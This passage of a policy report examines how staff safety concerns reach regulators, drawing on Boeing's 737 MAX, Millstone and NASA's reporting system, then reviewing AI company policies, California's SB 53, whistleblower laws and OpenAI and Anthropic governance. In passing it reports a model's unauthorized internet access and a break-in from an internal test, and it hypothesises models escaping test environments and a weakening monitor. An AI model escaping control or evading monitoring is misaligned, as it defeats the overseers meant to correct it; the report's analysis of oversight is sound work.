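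The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. Until 2005 it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. After that, it authorized Boeing, which appointed its own representatives. They dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers and advisers, which saved the agency time. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems said that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made. Under that system, engineers could therefore suffer for keeping quiet as well as for speaking up.

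The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, or one for about every 60 Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA.

### What the representatives did not tell the FAA

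Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several representatives had known about problems with MCAS:

- In 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided that no requirement had been broken.
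- Another raised the effect of false sensor readings on MCAS, and his colleagues largely dismissed the concern.
- Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered "catastrophic".

None of this reached the FAA, because the rules did not specifically require the representatives to report it. Some of them had seen a hazard but told only colleagues at Boeing. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it didn't have the information that might have led it to refuse.

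Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, employees can take a detailed rulebook as a reason to keep quiet about anything it doesn't mention. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans might have judged the FAA less harshly, but these findings rest largely on Boeing's own records.

### Pressure and fear at Boeing

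Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who had perceived pressure had perceived it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role. If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, roughly two-thirds did not respond, and they may have been more content or more afraid than those who did.

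When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he emphasized that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. But employees can know how to report a concern and still be afraid to do it.

Other Boeing employees spoke up and were ignored. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, that exhausted workers were skipping procedures, and recommended temporarily shutting down the production line. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first, but didn't meet with Pierson for more than five weeks. Pierson says he told Campbell at that meeting that the military would stop in such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

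Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson retired early that August, and the first crash came in October. There is no evidence that production faults caused either crash, so the crashes don't prove him right about the factory. But an experienced manager had given a clear written warning to someone with the power to act, and Muilenburg later confirmed that Boeing had not changed its production rate in response.

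The FAA had similar problems among its own staff. In a survey of its safety employees completed in February 2020, which only a quarter of them answered, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, so they did not report them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts on two design issues. Reporting a concern outside the company helps only if the people who receive it can get their own managers to listen.

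### The 2020 law and what followed

The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on its representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020). In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The act required the FAA to approve each representative directly and to appoint safety advisers to communicate with them throughout certification, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. This restored some of the direct contact that representatives had lost after 2005. The act also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal company-wide procedures for managing safety risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

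The act also made it unlawful for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with the representatives' work, and set civil penalties for doing so. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behavior intended to influence a representative improperly, such as threats, or as giving a representative other duties that conflict with the certification work. Quietly giving a representative a smaller raise might not meet this definition.

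The act required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had reorganized the unit to give representatives more independence, and the panel thought this reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and rankings that decide who is furloughed. Some representatives said their assignments had changed without their asking, or that their managers had begun to treat them differently.

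The panel also found problems with Boeing's other reporting channels. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently record those conversations or tell employees the outcome of their reports. A manager who set pay and promotions might also have to investigate a report about their own part of the company. Executives had little financial reason to fix these problems, since product safety determined only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

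In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA responded by barring Boeing from increasing production of the plane, and it kept a cap in place for more than a year. Boeing had to obey the FAA, whereas it had been able to refuse Pierson's 2018 request for a pause.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A year later it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee pressured a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. This kind of pressure evidently continued despite the law, although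 this time the FAA learned of it.

### Nuclear power and the repair of Millstone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can order them to shut down. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expects plants to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The statement is not binding, but the NRC's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, is. It bars a plant's owner and contractors from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation to the employer or the NRC. The NRC can fine an owner that breaks the rule or suspend its license. Employees can separately ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay.

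The rule also bans contract terms that discourage employees from going to the NRC, so a plant could not threaten to take away an engineer's pay for talking to the regulator.

The protection rule did not prevent a serious failure at Millstone, a plant in Connecticut with three reactors. In 1992 an engineer there, George Galatis, noticed that the company was moving all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refueling, although the safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. He spent about two years pressing the company to address this before going to the NRC. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff had known about the practice and not objected. Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

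That October the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent organization to oversee it. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed employees and reported on whether they were willing to raise concerns and how managers responded. The NRC's commissioners had to approve each restart. One reactor restarted in July 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never ran again.

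While its reactors were shut down, Northeast Utilities had a strong financial reason to make its employees feel safe to complain, because it could not sell power from the plant until it had satisfied the NRC. AI companies usually face the opposite incentive, since an employee's complaint might delay a launch. However, the reactors also needed technical work, so it is unclear how much the oversight of staff concerns delayed the restart, or how much of the improvement it caused.

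The NRC did not always use its power so firmly. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that the owner could inspect it for cracks. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002, and workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses, which suggests that a regulator can face commercial pressure even if it owns no shares in the company.

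### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove details that could identify people and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. Many of the reports then go into a public database.

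Someone who reports promptly also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if:

1. she broke the rule by accident;
2. the violation did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
3. the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
4. she reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

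NASA keeps reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System confidential, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which it passes to the authorities. This lets people admit honest mistakes but doesn't let them use the system to escape punishment for serious misconduct.

This immunity protects people from the FAA but not from their employers. Some aviation companies also have a separate Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the employer, the FAA and usually a union agree on a confidential, non-punitive way to report. The FAA's expert panel found that Boeing had such an agreement with a machinists' union in Washington state, but that some of its sites were not covered.

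NASA can't require an airline to change anything, and it usually can't check whether a report is true. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. The system is most useful for finding hazards that no single company would recognize from its own experience.

### Features that made reports count

Staff reports in these industries depended on four features. The table shows which of these features three of the cases had, and which ones AI developers had in late 2026.

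| Feature | Boeing before the crashes | Millstone after the 1996 order | NASA's reporting system | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside regulator able to stop operations | Yes | Yes | Yes, the FAA | Partly, in Europe |
| A recipient independent of the employer | Mostly not, because managers stood in between | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limited immunity or similar protection | Weak | Yes, against the employer | Yes, against the FAA | No immunity, and other protection varies |
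| Agreed technical standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, developers write their own |

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The developer could still train the model or use it internally in the United States, where no agency appears to have a general power to block a dangerous release. Employees of AI companies can take some concerns to public authorities, and staff at OpenAI can talk to embedded evaluators. But there appears to be no AI equivalent of NASA's system that would collect reports of near misses from every developer and warn the others.

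Boeing's case suggests that these features depend on one another. Boeing had detailed standards and a powerful regulator, but its representatives had no easy way to tell the regulator what worried them. An AI regulator that relied on summaries from executives could also miss employees' concerns. If reports went to an independent recipient with no power, companies might ignore even excellent ones.

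Immunity would also need a different form in AI. A pilot may mainly fear losing her license, but an AI evaluator has no license and instead needs protection from her employer and clear rules about what she may tell outsiders. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had asked for such rules. An AI version of NASA's system could also grant companies limited immunity for near misses they report promptly, which would give executives a reason to encourage reports.

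### Whether AI is too different

Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident data, and nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor well. AI researchers can't reliably predict how a new model will behave, so a regulator might not know which reports to act on. thezvi supports Robinson's call for a stronger safety culture but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligent AI.

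This is a good objection to copying other industries' technical standards, but a weaker objection to copying their reporting systems. Aviation has so much data partly because it asked people to report near misses. AI developers already have some near misses to report, such as the unauthorized internet access that an OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face break-in. With a shared reporting system, other developers could have learned about that access and checked their own tests, just as TWA's pilots might have taken precautions if they had known about the near miss at United.

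Many of the most important reports also required no advanced science. Galatis could compare Millstone's practices with its safety analysis. Boeing's representatives could have told the FAA how long the test pilot took to respond, even if nobody knew how often MCAS would fail. Some AI concerns are just as easy to check, as noted in the previous section.

Nuclear regulators also had to judge the risk of severe accidents before they had seen many. A 1975 study for the NRC estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The NRC later accepted that the study had understated its uncertainty. Such estimates would be even harder to make for AI, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

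When the science is unsettled, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the standards before it can sell the plane. An AI evaluator who wants to delay a launch usually has to convince executives that the model is dangerous, and she may fail because nobody understands the model well enough. If the developer had to convince a regulator that the model was safe, the same uncertainty would be a reason to wait. The regulator would still have to decide how much evidence was enough, because if it demanded certainty it might never approve a model.

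## What company reporting policies and whistleblower laws protect

An AI company's promises and the law can both protect employees who report a danger. Both protect only certain kinds of reports, made to certain recipients.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit contracts. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic made its main promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report was about that executive. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

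Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Meta has a similar code. Both forbid retaliation and let staff report anonymously, but they are general codes of business ethics that deal mainly with problems such as bribery and harassment. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI wrote that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A fault that makes an accident slightly more likely next year might not count as imminent.

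The European Union has somewhat helped the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblower policies. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice promised to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for example on a website. They also promised not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, but Meta refused.

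*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which includes whether a company promotes a healthy risk culture. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting existing practices. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. At many of these companies, an evaluator who distrusts her manager may therefore have no independent person to go to internally. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so their actual practice may be better or worse.

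### Whom SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of these promises into legal duties. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AGORA database reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53's main staff protections apply only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model injuring someone after its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Ana, the evaluator in the earlier example, would clearly qualify. An engineer who maintains the training software might not, even if she was the first to notice signs of the hazard in the logs.

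Contractors have no protection under these provisions. Late amendments to the bill removed them and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Some of the people who test models are contractors, who arguably need protection more than permanent staff because they may be easier to replace.

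### Which dangers count

A covered employee can report either of two things. One is that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

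- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, however large it is.

These thresholds exclude many serious concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her version is right, a danger to individual children would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

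Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which may be more useful. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer skips a test that its own framework requires, it has broken the law, and the employee doesn't have to prove that the test would have prevented a disaster.

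Other employees can use this route too. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects employees in general when they report a violation of the law to a government agency or to certain people inside the company. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees it doesn't cover. The engineer who noticed the odd logs could therefore report that the company had broken a promise in its framework, but she might have no protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

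A dispute over OpenAI's compliance shows where staff could help. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the watchdog the Midas Project had accused the company of not following its own framework. OpenAI had promised in May to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project found no such levels in the reports for three releases, most recently Astra. OpenAI says it complied with the law. It assessed the models under another of its frameworks, which reportedly has no separate category for loss of control.

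Outsiders can see only that the levels are missing from the published reports. An employee might know whether OpenAI ever assigned them and could tell the state's Attorney General.

### Whom staff may tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to:

1. the California Attorney General;
2. a federal authority;
3. a person with authority over her;
4. another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

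The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may. An employee who tells the office about a danger would have to rely on the older law, which protects her only if she thinks someone has broken the law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. In the earlier story, Ana's finding was cut to half a line in a summary that a vice-president overlooked. Under SB 53, she could have used this channel to get it to the directors, but they might not have seen it for three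 months, and the launch was only a week away. The directors also would not have had to act on it.

The channel has another weakness. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it, a stricter test that requires some objective basis. Anonymity should protect her if she fails that test, but if only four people ran a particular experiment, her manager might easily guess who sent the report.

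SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticized the law's whistleblower protections overall but praised this requirement. It could help people like the many respondents to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey who did not know about their company's reporting policy.

### What happens if the company retaliates

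A covered employee who sues must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a developer fires an evaluator for using an unapproved messaging app, two months after she reported a fault. If ten colleagues used the same app and kept their jobs, the company would probably struggle to prove it would have fired her anyway. This rule could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, if the employees could first show they had made a protected report to a permitted recipient.

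She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting. An order that kept her in her job might also keep her shares vesting. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. But SB 53 offers no reward for reporting and does not specifically address unvested equity.

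The penalties for breaking the law's safety rules are small for companies of this size. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is what OpenAI's average employee received in stock-based pay in about eight months of 2025. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

### Early use of SB 53

There appear to be no public lawsuits by employees under SB 53. Employees may have used the law in other ways, such as reporting to the Attorney General, without the public knowing, because those reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information about the reports every year, which should provide the first official evidence of whether employees use the law.

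The closest public case is a lawsuit filed in June 2026 by Devin Kim, an early xAI employee. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief company leaders on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force, so he is suing under other California law. He argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Kim may believe this, but the wording also reflects the older law's focus on violations. Under SB 53, a covered employee with the same concern could simply describe the danger. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

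On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its caption. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, and the office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI's staff therefore have an official who wants their evidence, and a report to his office could have more effect than an anonymous message to the board.

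OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The proposed federal law and other states

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November.

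Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the bill would fill the main gap in existing law, because an employee could report a danger without identifying a broken rule. They imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. In mid-2025, it was doubtful whether the law would have protected an employee who reported this to a government agency. SB 53 has since made the misdescription illegal in California.

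Under the bill, staff also could not sign away their right to report. But it would protect only reports made to government officials or inside the company, and the danger must be "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not protect someone who reported highly speculative future harms. Many of the most serious concerns about AI might fall into that category.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the pending FRONTIER Act is part of a package that could replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.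 Staff might then lose the protections in California's law, SB 53, unless Congress wrote equivalent ones.

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and appears to contain no staff protections like those in SB 53. But the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" to a supervisor or public body. They don't need to show that anyone broke a law, or that the danger could kill 50 people. Since 2025, Illinois has protected good-faith reports to the government or a supervisor about similar dangers. These ordinary employment laws may be more useful than an AI-specific law to an employee worried about a lawful but dangerous practice.

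### Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If an employer punishes them after they report, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons.

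The directive is broader than most American laws in two ways. Its definition of a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if technically lawful. It also protects some disclosures to the press, if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases) or the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger.

However, each member state applies the directive through its own law, and most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. It is unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco, even if the model she was worried about was sold in Paris.

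British law, which applies at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken a law. It can also protect disclosures to the press, under strict conditions. But an evaluator who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident might struggle to show that danger is "likely".

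### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic's employees gained new protections when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get her job back, along with lost pay. The Act also requires listed companies to give staff a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns to the board's audit committee.

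Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an employee whose information leads the SEC to impose more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. OpenAI's staff can already seek these rewards, because private companies can also defraud investors. The Act also entitles an employee to double back pay if her employer punishes her for reporting to the SEC, but only if she contacted the SEC, not just her manager, before the retaliation.

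These laws protect investors, so they cover a dangerous AI model only if the company has misled investors about it. Suppose a developer tells shareholders that it tests every new model for attempts to evade monitoring, and an evaluator knows that it didn't test the last two models. She could report the statement as misleading if investors would consider it important. If the company had said only that its tests might miss serious problems, she would have no false statement to report.

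A company can therefore narrow this protection by warning investors frankly. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its safeguards might be inadequate, so an employee who reports that they are inadequate may have no securities claim, even if the report is correct.

### A worked example

Lena is a safety researcher at a large listed developer in California. Her company plans to train its next model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The change is legal, and it makes the model faster. Lena tests the company's monitor on 100 planted cases of misbehavior. It caught 95 under the old training method but catches only 60 under the new one.

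Lena first tells her manager. SB 53 covers her because her job is to assess loss-of-control risks, and her manager is a permitted recipient of her report. She would find it harder to show a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, because a weaker monitor doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Her case would be stronger if the model had already tried to escape its test environment and the monitor was the main safeguard against another attempt. If she argues only that the next generation of models will be harder to oversee, a court might find the danger too speculative. No judge appears to have ruled on this yet, so nobody knows how strict courts will be.

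She would have a stronger claim to protection if the company's safety framework promised to keep the monitor's detection rate above 90%, because training the model this way would then violate the framework and therefore SB 53. She might also be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the company had told investors that its monitoring was as effective as ever.

Lena's manager does nothing, so she shows her results to an evaluator from a nonprofit that works inside the company. No American law discussed here clearly protects this, even though the evaluator may be the person best able to understand the problem. Her main defense would be to prove that the company had allowed the conversation. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbors for outside evaluators alongside whistleblower protections, but SB 53 contains no safe harbor. If the evaluator worked for the federal government's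 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Lena could argue that she had told "a federal authority".

Finally, she goes to a journalist. SB 53 doesn't protect her, and neither would the federal bill if it became law. If she worked in the EU, she might be protected after reporting to the authorities and waiting three months, but only if the change also breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose.

| Whom Lena tells | If the change breaks no rule | If it breaks the company's framework |
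|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53, if the danger is specific and substantial enough | SB 53 and California's general law |
| The Attorney General | The same | The same |
| An outside evaluator at a nonprofit | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| A journalist | No clear protection | No clear protection |

Lena would have been safer going to the Attorney General after her manager ignored her. But if the change breaks no rule, the Attorney General may have no legal basis for stopping it, even though the law could protect her job.

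### The case for confidentiality

The companies have good reasons for not wanting Lena to call a journalist. She might have to describe the new training method to explain her concern, and a rival could copy it. Other disclosures could be more dangerous. A report that a model helps people make a biological weapon might reveal how to get that help, and hackers could use a description of a security flaw to steal the model. Bullock and Arnold also warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give their employer's technical secrets to competitors.

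Lawmakers have mostly protected sensitive information by limiting who can receive a report. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing a report to another part of government. Developers can remove sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two.

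Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity for sharing secrets in confidence with a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It has no such provision for reporting dangers that are legal. Lena could use this immunity if the training change broke her company's framework, but perhaps not if the change was only reckless.

These rules make sense when officials have the expertise and power to act on a report. When they don't, staff have a stronger argument for going public as a last resort, as "A Right to Warn" proposed in 2024. A public warning can leave out some details. Lena could say that the monitor's detection rate had fallen from 95% to 60% without explaining the training method. That figure would be of little use to a rival, but it would show outsiders what to ask the company about. A law could protect disclosures limited in this way, though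 someone would still have to decide which details were safe to publish.

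## Whether boards, trusts and share classes can act on staff concerns

Whistleblower law might save Lena's job after she warns that her company's monitor is failing, but it can't stop the company from training the model. Only someone with authority over the company can do that. How useful they are to her depends on whether they hear of her concern, whether they gain from a release, and whether they can stop a launch or a training run. It also helps to know whether they have ever used that power.

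### OpenAI's foundation and its committees

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the foundation received about 26% of its shares. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but when the business restructured, nearly the same people sat on both boards.

A test result that worries OpenAI's evaluators goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that reviews models and their safeguards before launch. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership picks the panel's members, and the panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision and can launch a model even if the panel recommends a delay.

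The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can require extra safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it a few months later. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. OpenAI made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could otherwise have blocked the company's restructuring. It also committed to having the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions.

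These powers are strong on paper, but the strongest measure in the undertakings is halting a release. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, because most of its wealth is its stake in the company. A delay that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give away, much as it would leave less for the charities that Maya chose.

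It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he would not say whether it had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Employees deciding whether to write to the committee therefore have no record to show whether it acts on what it hears. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 still addressed their letter to its safety committees, so some staff evidently think it worth trying.

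The undertakings could also change. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California's attorney general may be less willing to agree now that he is suing the company.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has split control between a trust and its seven founders. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of those seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three by itself. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the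 trustees as "financially disinterested", so they should not profit from a launch.

They can't stop one either. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them with directors who would. If Ana had a week before launch, this would almost certainly take too long.

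The directors could act in time, since a board can order a delay or remove a chief executive. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the executive in charge also reports serious breaches of its safety rules to them. But directors can have a larger financial stake in the company than the trustees who choose them. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 restricted stock units, according to Financial Express. These were worth about $770,000 at the 24 November share price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Hastings is rich enough that neither sum need influence him, but a less wealthy director might find a stake of that size harder to ignore.

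The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose, however many other shares exist. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can usually direct it, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) and other accounts of the filing. If no majority forms, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, subject to a quorum. Each founder's own shares add about 1.6% of the vote, so all seven together would have roughly 61%.

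The founder share was added after the first draft of the prospectus, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). It has no fixed end date, but it starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking the share back, and that the trust keeps its right to elect directors.

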